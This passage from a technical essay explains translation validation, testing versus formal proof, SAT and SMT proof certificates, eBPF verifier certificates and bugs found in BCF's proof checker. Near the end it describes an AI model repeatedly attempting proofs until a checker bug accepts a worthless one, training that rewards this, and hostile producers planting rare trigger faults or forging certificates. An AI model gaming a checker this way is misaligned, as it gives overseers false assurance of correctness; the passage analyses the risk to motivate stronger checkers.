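With this check, GCC no longer belongs to the trusted base, and it does not matter whether GCC follows the C standard. Matt, an seL4 developer, said on the project's mailing list that a random number generator could serve as the compiler if someone could show that its output matched the source. The trusted base does include the SMT solvers and the tool that prepares their queries. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes a start on repeating the argument inside Isabelle, so that the kernel checker could examine it. Others have since built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems'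 *Proving compilation correctness*.

### Proofs in place of solver answers

In 2026 several groups turned to proof assistants for cases that solvers could not handle. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) attributes Alive2's timeouts to encoding a whole function as one solver query and breaking its numbers into individual bits. It instead uses language models to automate proofs in Lean. A Lean proof can use induction to cover any number of loop iterations, and Lean's kernel checks the proof regardless of how the model found it.

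This also removes the solver from the trusted base, which is worth doing because solvers can be wrong. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), which concerns programs for the Ethereum blockchain, cites a similar case. In experiments with Dynamo, a validator that compares unoptimised LLVM code with the optimised assembly code produced by three compilers, one solver returned a false counterexample.

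### Where checking each run works best

Checking each run suits generators that are large, opaque or often changed, although the validator needs updating when it cannot handle a new optimisation or when the language changes. For a small, stable compiler whose users cannot tolerate a rejection, it may be better to prove the compiler correct once.

Translation validation also requires an existing reference that the output has to match. Compilers always have one, because the source program defines what the compiled code should do. So does a translator between programming languages, even if the translator is a language model. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compares a C program with its Rust translation in LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers for both languages can produce. A slow, simple version of a routine can also serve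 as the reference for fast AI-written GPU code. If someone asks a model in English for a new program, there is no earlier version to compare it with. A faithful translation also reproduces any mistakes in the reference, so if a C program calculates the wrong tax, a faithful Rust translation will too.

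## What does a checked proof establish that testing does not?

Developers release most software without a certificate, after running it on some inputs and seeing that the results look right. Each passed test establishes that the program worked once, on one input, whereas a checked proof establishes that the program meets its specification on every input the theorem covers, including those nobody has tried.

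A short function from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, illustrates the difference. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, use it as their opening example. Given a start lo, a limit hi and a step, it counts the numbers in a range. From 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, there are four: 0, 3, 6 and 9. If step > 0 and lo < hi, the function computes

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

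and rounds the division down, which here gives 1 + 9 / 3 = 4. The danger is overflow. The inputs are signed 64-bit numbers, from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so hi − 1 − lo can be as large as 2⁶⁴ − 2, twice the largest signed number. CPython's programmers therefore used unsigned arithmetic, which runs from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and wraps around.

There are about 2¹⁹⁰ combinations of inputs with step > 0 and lo < hi, far too many to test. A proof that the function never miscounts them takes three steps:

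- Arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴ gives the exact result whenever the exact result lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1.
- The exact value of hi − 1 − lo lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 2, so the subtraction is right.
- Dividing by a step of at least 1 cannot increase this value, so adding 1 gives at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, which also fits.

Suppose a programmer had used signed arithmetic instead. A million tests on ranges between −1,000 and 1,000, the kind people usually write, would all pass. Tests that drew lo and hi uniformly from all 64-bit numbers would expose the overflow within a few tries, because about a quarter of the pairs with lo < hi are too far apart for their difference to fit in a signed 64-bit number. What a tester learns therefore depends heavily on which inputs they pick. Nobody could prove the signed version correct, whatever inputs they had tested, because the subtraction can overflow.

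### What a million passed tests are worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws N inputs independently at random. The probability that all N tests pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when N is a million and p is 3 in a million. A million passes therefore rule out any failure rate above about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

This result takes little work, applies to a program of any complexity, and doesn't require the tester to see the code. But p is the failure rate for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. If users choose their inputs differently, their failure rate could be anything.

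Rare faults are also hard to hit. If a single 64-bit value triggers a fault, a billion random tests will include that value with probability 10⁹ / 2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 100 billion. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the fault:

| Inputs that trigger the fault | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a millisecond |
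| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 2³² | 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 million years |

An accidental fault that affects one value in 2⁶⁴ may never matter. But even without knowing which tests the consumer will run, a hostile producer can plant such a fault on purpose and tell an accomplice which value triggers it. A producer who knows the tests can pass them with a program that only stores the right answers.

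Proof-carrying code handles such a trigger like any other branch. If the program contains "if x = k, write to address a", the verification condition includes

x = k ⇒ writable(a)

If the policy does not make address a writable, the producer cannot prove this, and the consumer rejects the program, however rare k is. Hiding k does not help either. If the program compared a cryptographic hash of x with a stored number, someone reading the code could not work out which x triggers the write, but the producer would have to prove that no x has that hash. The consumer can reject the program without finding the trigger, because the producer must supply the proof.

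In practice, testers rarely draw inputs purely at random. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and most fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. This finds many more bugs, but the inputs are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, so a million passing runs do not give the 3-in-a-million bound.

### Random tests of CompCert and its rivals

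Researchers have run the same tests on verified and unverified compilers, so the two can be compared directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

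The difficulty was generating programs with only one right answer. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order of evaluation in f() + g(). If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could give different results. Csmith therefore analysed each program while generating it and discarded any piece that introduced such a dependence.

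Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and each commercial compiler did both within a few hours. One version of GCC got the comparison 1 > 255 wrong when the two numbers had different types.

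"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports about six CPU-years (six years on one processor) of testing on CompCert, which found wrong-code errors in two places. Six of the errors were in the part of the front end that the proof did not then cover. One of these affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so the result was false.

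The other two errors came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler reserved 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction that has only 16 bits for the amount. The description left out this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction, but the assembler rejected it.

Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimisation passes of every compiler they tested except CompCert. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the development version became the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error.

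CompCert also optimises less than its rivals, so it has fewer places for such bugs. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Csmith found wrong-code bugs even with optimisation off, two in GCC and nine in LLVM.

The same study illustrates that a low failure rate on one kind of input may not hold for others. In a run of a million Csmith programs, the share that LLVM miscompiled fell from 0.2% for version 1.9 to 0.0002% for version 2.8, as its developers fixed the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported. A decade later, Alive2 found dozens of new bugs in LLVM. Some were probably in newer code, but the low rate also applied only to the kind of program Csmith generated, which at the time had no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

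### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. For each library, somebody writes one or more *entry points*, short pieces of code that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. The fuzzer supplies the bytes and detects crashes. An entry point therefore implies a simple specification, that the library must not crash on any input. Fuzzing checks this only for the inputs it tries.

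In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a study in which Claude proved such specifications for all inputs up to a size limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each of them, the theorem guarantees that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code).

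OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the procedure. The team automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications and compiled the programs to machine code for RISC-V, a processor family with a simple instruction set. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. As with Touchstone, the compiler is not in the trusted base.

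The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to review by hand, but Rocq's kernel checker can check them. OpenNET mentions one program of 18,000 instructions whose proof took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, CompCert's entire development in 2009 was 42,000 lines.

A false theorem has no proof, so if a bug can crash a program, no one can prove the program crash-free until someone fixes the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

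Fuzzers had tested the same libraries for the same kind of failure, so these bugs are good evidence of what sampling misses. But they don't show how much the proofs contributed to finding them, because Claude also had to study the code closely, and AI models now find many bugs just by reading code. The proofs add the guarantee for the fixed programs.

This guarantee holds only for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with musl, a small standard library. According to the study, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc. Compiling for another processor produces different machine code, which needs its own proof. The guarantee also covers only what the entry points do, so it doesn't apply to an application that calls the library's functions in another order or calls functions that no entry point reaches.

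A no-crash theorem also has the same limitation as the fuzz test it came from, since an image decoder that returns the wrong picture satisfies both. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely cause the failures automated tools look for. To exclude logic bugs, someone has to write those rules down. The October study did this for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, which Claude proved correct against RFC 1950, the published description of zlib's data format.

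### Other processors and other properties

Extending such proofs to ordinary computers is hard but possible. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a Lean proof that covers every run of one program, compiled for a 64-bit x86 processor with glibc. Before such a program reaches its own code, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. The startup routine that compares two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in glibc, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl.

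Leip lists the theorem's assumptions. The processor must match the one in the developers' test machine, the operating system must grant every request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during startup. A proof about "every run" covers only the runs that meet such conditions, so a consumer has to read them to know whether the proof applies.

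Proofs can also establish properties that no test could reveal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the ARM machine code of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. A tester can run the program to confirm that messages arrive and decrypt properly, but this does not expose a failure of forward secrecy, because the failure would be a calculation that some attacker could do and the tester has not thought of. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people still have to trust.

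### What testing does better

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured when someone says a system is verified, because verified systems still have bugs. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib that was written and verified in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof had not covered.

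According to totals quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026), the fuzzer found no memory errors in the application's own code in 105 million runs, but it found two bugs outside the boundary of the proofs. As with CompCert, the errors that testing found were outside what had been proved. Testing can find such errors because it runs the whole program on a real machine, including the parts that the theorem leaves out or assumes to be correct.

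Testing can also find errors in the mathematical description on which a proof depends. For example, CompCert's PowerPC model omitted a 16-bit limit. Every proof used the same faulty model, so only a comparison with something outside it, not more proof, could reveal the mistake.

Nor does a tester need a complete specification. Anthropic had Claude test over 100 popular Python packages by reading a function's documentation, working out what should be true of its results, and trying generated inputs. Claude found a bug in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The formula was numerically unstable, meaning that small rounding errors could grow large enough to spoil the result. A proof that treated the numbers as exact would have missed this. (Claude's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers traced the cause themselves.)

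Tests also need no model of the processor and no loop invariants, and a developer can rerun them within minutes of changing the program. Testing is often enough for software where an occasional error does little harm and nobody is trying to cause one.

### Using tests and proofs together

Anyone who wants to prove a statement should first try to refute it. When a prover fails to find a proof, the statement may be false or the prover may be too weak, and hours of work may not show which. If the statement is false for one input in a hundred, 300 random tests will probably find a counterexample in less than a second. For example, the claim that signed arithmetic works in CPython's range function would fail within ten tests on random 64-bit numbers. Isabelle and Rocq both have tools that search for counterexamples by random testing.

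Tests are also useful for checking a model before anyone proves theorems about it. Python has no precise written definition, so Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before attempting any proof, they ran each copy on tens of thousands of inputs and compared its results with real Python's. A second AI agent then reviewed the work, and by November 2026 it had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. By then the project had also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

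The theorems in this project are about the Lean copies. Only tests and review connect the copies to the C code, so a rare difference between the two could remain, and the theorem would then not be true of Python itself. The proofs about machine code avoid this gap because they start from the program's actual bytes, but they still depend on a description of the processor.

A formal model can improve testing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recommends using such models as references for fuzzing, so that a fuzzer can detect wrong answers as well as crashes. A failed proof can also show the tester which input to try. If the only condition left to prove is that hi − 1 − lo is below 2⁶³, the obvious next test is a range that violates it.

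Theorem has tried to combine the two methods more closely. Its *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* introduces *fractional proof decomposition*, which uses reasoning about a program's structure to decide what to test. With ordinary random testing, a fault a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many tests to find. Theorem reports that the work its method requires grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so making a fault a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount of work.

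## Where are certificates from untrusted solvers checked today?

Many formal checks depend on a solver's answer. Alive2, for example, approves an optimisation when Z3 reports that no input makes the two versions of a function differ, but Z3 is a large program with known bugs. Users of *SAT solvers*, the simplest kind of solver, now routinely request a proof of such answers and check it.

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If the answer is yes, the solver returns the assignment, and anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. A no comes with no assignment to check, although it is often the answer that matters. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points to security analyses whose strongest results are negative, such as the finding that no attack on a protocol exists. In such an analysis,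 a wrong no from the solver would falsely indicate that the protocol is safe.

### Refuting a formula clause by clause

SAT solvers work on lists of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of its parts to be true. Here are four:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No assignment satisfies all of the clauses. With two variables you can try all four assignments, but a formula with a thousand variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a proof has to rule out many at a time. It does this by adding clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches the *empty clause*, which has no parts and so cannot be true.

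To check a new clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and looks for a contradiction. The only inference it needs is that if all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true. Two new clauses are enough here.

- **Clause 5 is "a".** Assume a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both parts of clause 2 false. So a must be true.
- **Clause 6 is the empty clause.** Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and both parts of clause 4 are false.

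### DRAT and LRAT

The two main file formats for these proofs are DRAT and LRAT. Both write variables as numbers and end each list with a 0. With a as 1 and b as 2, the proof looks like this:

| New clause | In DRAT | In LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| a | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| The empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

An LRAT line gives the number of the new clause, its contents, and a hint that lists the earlier clauses the checker needs, in order. The first line means "clause 5 is a; use clauses 1 and 2". DRAT leaves out the hints, so the checker has to search the earlier clauses for the ones that force a value. An LRAT checker looks up the clauses in the hint instead, which makes it faster and small enough to prove correct. It doesn't have to trust the hints, because it rejects the proof if a hint names a clause that forces nothing.

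Both formats also allow steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses. For instance, a solver may introduce a new variable x and add clauses that make x true exactly when a and b are both true. These clauses cannot follow from the original formula, because it does not mention x. But any assignment that satisfied the original formula could be extended with a value for x that satisfies the new clauses, so if the larger formula has no solution, the original had none either. RAT in both names stands for resolution asymmetric tautology, the test that such a clause must pass. The D in DRAT stands for deletion. Both formats allow a proof to delete clauses that are no longer needed, which reduces the memory the checker uses.

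Competition rules helped make it normal for solvers to produce proofs. The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, introduced tracks for certified "unsatisfiable" answers in 2013 and later required proofs for entry to its main track.

### Checkers that are themselves verified

In the usual procedure, according to *Happy Ending* (2024), the solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast unverified tool shortens it and adds hints, and a formally verified checker checks the resulting LRAT proof. The unverified tool does not need to be trusted, because the checker tests every step of its output.

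A verified checker can be fast. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) presents an LRAT checker proved correct in the proof assistant ACL2. The checker processed a proof with 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as the unverified tool. A later checker, cake_lpr, was built with CakeML, so its correctness theorem extends to the machine code.

*Happy Ending* uses cake_lpr to help prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solver CaDiCaL can write LRAT directly, so its proof went straight to cake_lpr while the solver was still running. This added little time and avoided storing the proof. The certificate covers only the formulas, so two further checks had to confirm that the shortcuts used in writing them were correct and that the separate cases together covered every possibility.

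The checker also has to read the right formula. Philipp's fast LRAT checker, which AI agents wrote in Rust, has a theorem that if it accepts, the bytes of the input file describe a formula that no assignment satisfies. The checker is as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and faster on eight. The threads can check clauses in parallel because checking a clause requires only the text of the earlier clauses. One thread can use clause 5 while another is still checking it, and if any check fails, the checker cannot accept the proof on the basis of those checks.

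### A proof of 200 terabytes

In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a SAT solver to show that it is impossible to divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered a prize for solving this problem.

The formula has one variable per number, and the variable is true if the number is in the first group. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the formula contains the clauses "x₃ or x₄ or x₅", which prevents all three numbers from being in the second group, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅", which does the same for the first. Every other triple of this kind adds two more clauses. The formula is finite because the numbers up to 7,825 are enough to produce a contradiction.

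Heule and colleagues split the problem into many cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified checker. The check required solving the million cases again and adding hints in a format similar to LRAT, which increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

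| Task | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Solve all the cases | 508 days |
| Add the hints | 871 days |
| Check the proofs with the verified checker | 2,608 days |
| Check that the cases cover every possibility | 12 minutes |

Checking thus took five times as long as solving, so the consumer gained trust but saved no time. The verified checker needed far less memory, at most 67 megabytes compared with 1.59 gigabytes for the tool that added the hints. Later checkers improved the ratio, as the small overhead in *Happy Ending* illustrates.

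In 2017 Heule proved that 160 is the largest n for which five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to n without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. The proof was about two petabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean one, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

### Certificates for facts about numbers

An SMT solver also reasons about numbers and functions, so its proofs need additional kinds of steps. Philipp's AI agents extended Z3 to write certificates that combine LRAT-style steps with these. For linear inequalities, the certificate gives a coefficient for each one. Suppose the solver answers that no x and y satisfy all three of these:

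- x + y ≤ 3
- −x ≤ −2 (that is, x ≥ 2)
- −y ≤ −2 (that is, y ≥ 2)

With the coefficients 1, 1 and 1, the checker adds the three inequalities and gets 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

Philipp applied this to Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs and normally accepts Z3's answers without proof. The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus generated for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers' own code. The system also covers claims that a solution is optimal, which nobody can confirm by inspection because they imply that no better solution exists.

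### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel, for instance to process network traffic. These eBPF programs descend from the Berkeley Packet Filter, the interpreter that Necula and Lee's filters outperformed in 1996. Before Linux runs one, a static analyser called the eBPF verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes.

The analyser finds its own proofs under tight limits on time and memory, so it uses simple methods. For each value it tracks a range and the bits that are certain, but it mostly ignores relations between values. It therefore rejects some safe programs, and a harmless change by the compiler can cause a rejection.

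Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that records two stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes s bytes, where s is at most 800, and the program stops if the call reports an error. The second call starts at byte s and may write at most 800 − s bytes. If s is 300, for example, the second call starts at byte 300 and may write 500 bytes, so it cannot go past byte 800. The same is true for every s, but the analyser treats the two values separately:

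| Value | Range according to the analyser |
|---|---|
| Start of the second write, s | 0 to 800 |
| Its maximum length, 800 − s | 0 to 800 |
| Its end, start + length | 0 to 1,600 |

Since 1,600 is past the end of the buffer, the analyser rejects the program.

Two systems let the producer supply the missing argument, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF. In both, Linux constructs a formula stating that the program takes this path and the safety check fails. For the stack traces, it amounts to

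0 ≤ s ≤ 800 ∧ s + (800 − s) > 800

An SMT solver outside the operating-system kernel then has to prove that no s satisfies this. In the real formula, the first s in the sum passes through conversions from 32 to 64 bits and back, so the proof must also deal with those. Write o for the converted start and t for the end of the write, o + (800 − s). The certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

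| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1–2 | s + (800 − s) = 800 |
| 3–22 | o = s, so the conversions change nothing |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 25–29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30–31 | If the formula is true, then t > 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

The proof never uses the bounds on s, because s and −s cancel for any value of s, even in arithmetic that wraps around. Linux checks each step of the proof, accepts the second write and continues its analysis.

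Other certificates show that the program can never take a certain path. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a patch proposal, describes a program that fills a register with copies of one unknown bit, giving −1 or 0, and then takes the bitwise AND with −134, giving −134 or 0. One path requires the result to equal −136, which is impossible. But the analyser no longer records that all the bits were copies of one another, so it follows the path, finds an error there and rejects the program. The proof that the path is impossible takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes, twenty times the size of the proof for the buffer.

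Such gaps also occur in practical tools. In a reply on the Linux mailing list, Sun analysed a monitoring program that checks that a number is at most 499, then uses its lowest nine bits as a position in a 501-byte record. The program checks a copy of the number, and the analyser does not apply the result to the original. Because nine bits can represent numbers up to 511, the analyser rejects the access.

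### Who runs the solver

BCF runs the solver when someone loads a program. When a check fails, the analyser goes back through the instructions that affect it and records exactly what they compute. Linux pauses the analysis and sends the resulting formula to an ordinary program outside the operating-system kernel, where the solver cvc5 searches for a proof. Solvers of this kind have over 500,000 lines of code, according to Sun, while BCF's proof checker has about 5,000.

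Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, moves this work to the compiler. The compiler runs a copy of Linux's analyser to find where the analyser will get stuck, and stores all the proofs in the program file. The computer that loads the program then needs no solver. But each proof must refute the exact formula that Linux constructs, so a new version of the analyser could make old certificates useless.

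BCF's checker scans the proof once and supports 50 rules. Sun notes that two would be enough in theory. One splits numbers into bits, which turns the formula into a SAT problem, and the other is resolution, a basic rule for combining clauses. The remaining rules keep proofs short. With only those two, even s + (800 − s) = 800 would need a long proof about individual bits and carries.

In Sun's tests, BCF made 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%) loadable. In preliminary comments, Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of eBPF, asked why BCF's collection contained about 1,500 program files instead of 512, and said that many of the failures he had looked at were similar. Sun explained that there were 1,588 files before he removed those that the analyser handled in the same way. He had obtained the files by compiling the same source programs with different compilers and settings, so even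 the 512 include several versions of some programs. The 79% result therefore shows that BCF can repair most failures of this kind in a few well-known projects, but it is weaker evidence about rejected programs from elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues later tested all 1,588 files, and 1,226 loaded, nearly the same share. They also report that BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF have together let Linux accept thousands of safe programs it had rejected.

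Sun's certificates ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, which is about the maximum Sun allowed. The largest took just under three seconds to check. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, 98.6% of certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds. The rest had a median size of 5.4 kilobytes and took BCF's checker a median of 110 microseconds. These times don't include running the solver, which BCF users also have to wait for.

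Both systems leave the analyser in the trusted base and add the checker to it. Adding the checker is a risk, since Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker.

### Not yet in mainline Linux

Neither system appears to be in mainline Linux, the official version. Sun submitted BCF in November 2025 as a request for comments, and only privileged users could use the feature. Cai and colleagues had to add the patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 themselves. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), an abstract for an October 2026 conference, still describes Linux's analyser as finding and checking all its own proofs.

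More ambitious designs would replace the analyser's search altogether. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (2021), Nelson, Wang and Torlak proposed one that used general proofs in Lean, but according to Cai and colleagues the proofs became very large and the project ended. Fink and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich are trying a narrower kind of certificate, which supplies loop invariants and facts about pointers, much as a stack map supplies types. Their prototype handles only some eBPF programs, but early results suggest it does particularly well on large ones, where the present analyser must explore many paths.

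Fink names the safety policy as a central problem. The producer and Linux would have to share exact rules for every instruction, every function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and update them as Linux changes. The lack of a shared policy probably also held back the original proof-carrying code. BCF largely avoids this problem because Linux's analyser determines what needs proving, and the producer only has to prove the conditions it receives.

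## What if the checker is wrong?

A certificate is only as reliable as the checker that accepts it, and checkers have bugs too. These bugs do little harm when the producer is a compiler or solver designed to write valid certificates. Such a program produces the same few kinds of certificate repeatedly, so it may never trigger a bug that affects only unusual ones.

A producer that keeps trying until something passes is more dangerous, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an AI model attempts a hard theorem many times. One attempt in a million is a real proof, and one in 100,000 triggers a bug that makes the checker accept it. On average, ten of every eleven accepted certificates are worthless. If g is the chance that an attempt is a real proof and b the chance that it passes because of a bug, the worthless share is b / (b + g). A harder theorem raises this share by lowering g without changing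 b, and for a false theorem g is 0, so every accepted certificate is worthless. Training that rewards accepted proofs can also raise b, because the model gets the same reward whether or not the proof is real. A hostile producer can read the checker's code and look for the bug instead of relying on chance.

### Small cores

The oldest remedy is to keep the checker small enough for a sceptical consumer to read, like Necula and Lee's five pages of C. In the 1970s, Robin Milner had found another way to limit what people must trust, in a proof assistant called LCF. Theorems in LCF are a protected data type that only a few functions can create, one for each rule of logic. One such function takes the theorems P ⇒ R and P and returns the theorem R. The rest of the system can call these functions in any order but cannot make a theorem any other way, so its bugs cannot produce a false one. Paulson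 (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner designed the programming language ML specifically to support this.

LCF checks each proof step as it happens and can then discard it. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants descend from this design. Lean and Rocq instead store the whole proof as a *proof object*, data that another program can check later on another machine. Necula and Lee's certificates were also proof objects, so the consumer never had to run the producer's prover.

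### Proving the rules as well

Even if the proof checker is small, the consumer has to trust the rules it applies. One rule in Touchstone's policy allows the conclusion readable(a + 4 × i) if a is the address of an array of n integers and 0 ≤ i < n. If someone had typed i ≤ n by mistake, the checker would have accepted programs that read one element past the end of the array, even if the checker's code had no bugs. The consumer also had to trust the program that computed the verification condition.

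Around 2000, Andrew Appel and his colleagues developed *foundational proof-carrying code*, which removes both from the trusted base. The consumer publishes only a general logic, a description of how each machine instruction changes the state, and a definition of safety, for example that the machine never blocks. The producer has to prove from the machine description that the program meets this definition.

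The producer then defines the types and proves the typing rules. For example, the producer might define "an array of n integers at address a" to mean that the word at a + 4 × i is readable and contains an integer for every i from 0 to n − 1. The correct array rule follows from this definition, but a producer could not prove the mistyped rule because the definition does not cover the address a + 4 × n. The producer also proves Floyd's backward rules for instructions as theorems about the machine. This takes much more proving, but most of the proofs concern the type system and the processor, so producers can reuse them for every program.

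### Thirteen bugs in a Linux checker

BCF, the system that lets Linux accept solver proofs about small programs its own analyser would reject, uses the older arrangement. Its checker, about 5,000 lines of C inside the operating-system kernel, trusts its 50 rules. Cai and colleagues tried to formalise this checker and found 13 bugs:

| Class of error | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the checker did not check | 1 | It read the premises and then accepted whatever equation the producer had supplied |
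| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule ignored the possibility that a product wraps around |
| Missing checks on what a rule receives | 4 | Rules meant for true-or-false formulas also accepted numbers |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker wrote past the end of an array |

The wrap-around error is easy to make because, for ordinary whole numbers and a positive a, y × a < x × a is true exactly when y < x. This fails for signed 8-bit numbers. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so −128 < 0 is true although 64 < 0 is false. The rule needed a condition that the products fit in the available bits, and Cai and colleagues noticed it was missing when they tried and failed to prove the rule.

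One unsound rule is enough to make a checker accept a proof of any claim, because anything follows from a false statement. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a copy of Linux with BCF's checker accepted forged certificates, which could have let unsafe programs through.

None of this had shown up in ordinary use. In the 361 program files from BCF's evaluation, 7.2% of the proof steps were of a kind the checker never examined. The certificate for the two stack traces in an 800-byte buffer contains one such step. The solver had filled these steps in correctly, so the right programs loaded. Cai and colleagues also ran all 1,588 program files in BCF's collection through a verified replacement for the checker, and Linux accepted or rejected each one as before. Testing more correct certificates would not have exposed the missing check.

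### Keel

The replacement is called Keel. It reads the same certificates as BCF's checker, and its developers proved three things about it in Lean:

- If Keel accepts a certificate, no assignment of values satisfies the formula that Linux constructed.
- Keel's C code never does anything that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates, even if a request for memory fails partway through.
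- The time and memory it needs grow at most in proportion to the size of its input.

The proof of the first theorem uses induction over the steps of the certificate to show that every line so far is true whenever the formula from Linux is true. This holds for the line that assumes the formula, and a separate proof for each of the other 49 rules shows that the rule preserves it. So if the last line is "false", the formula can never be true.

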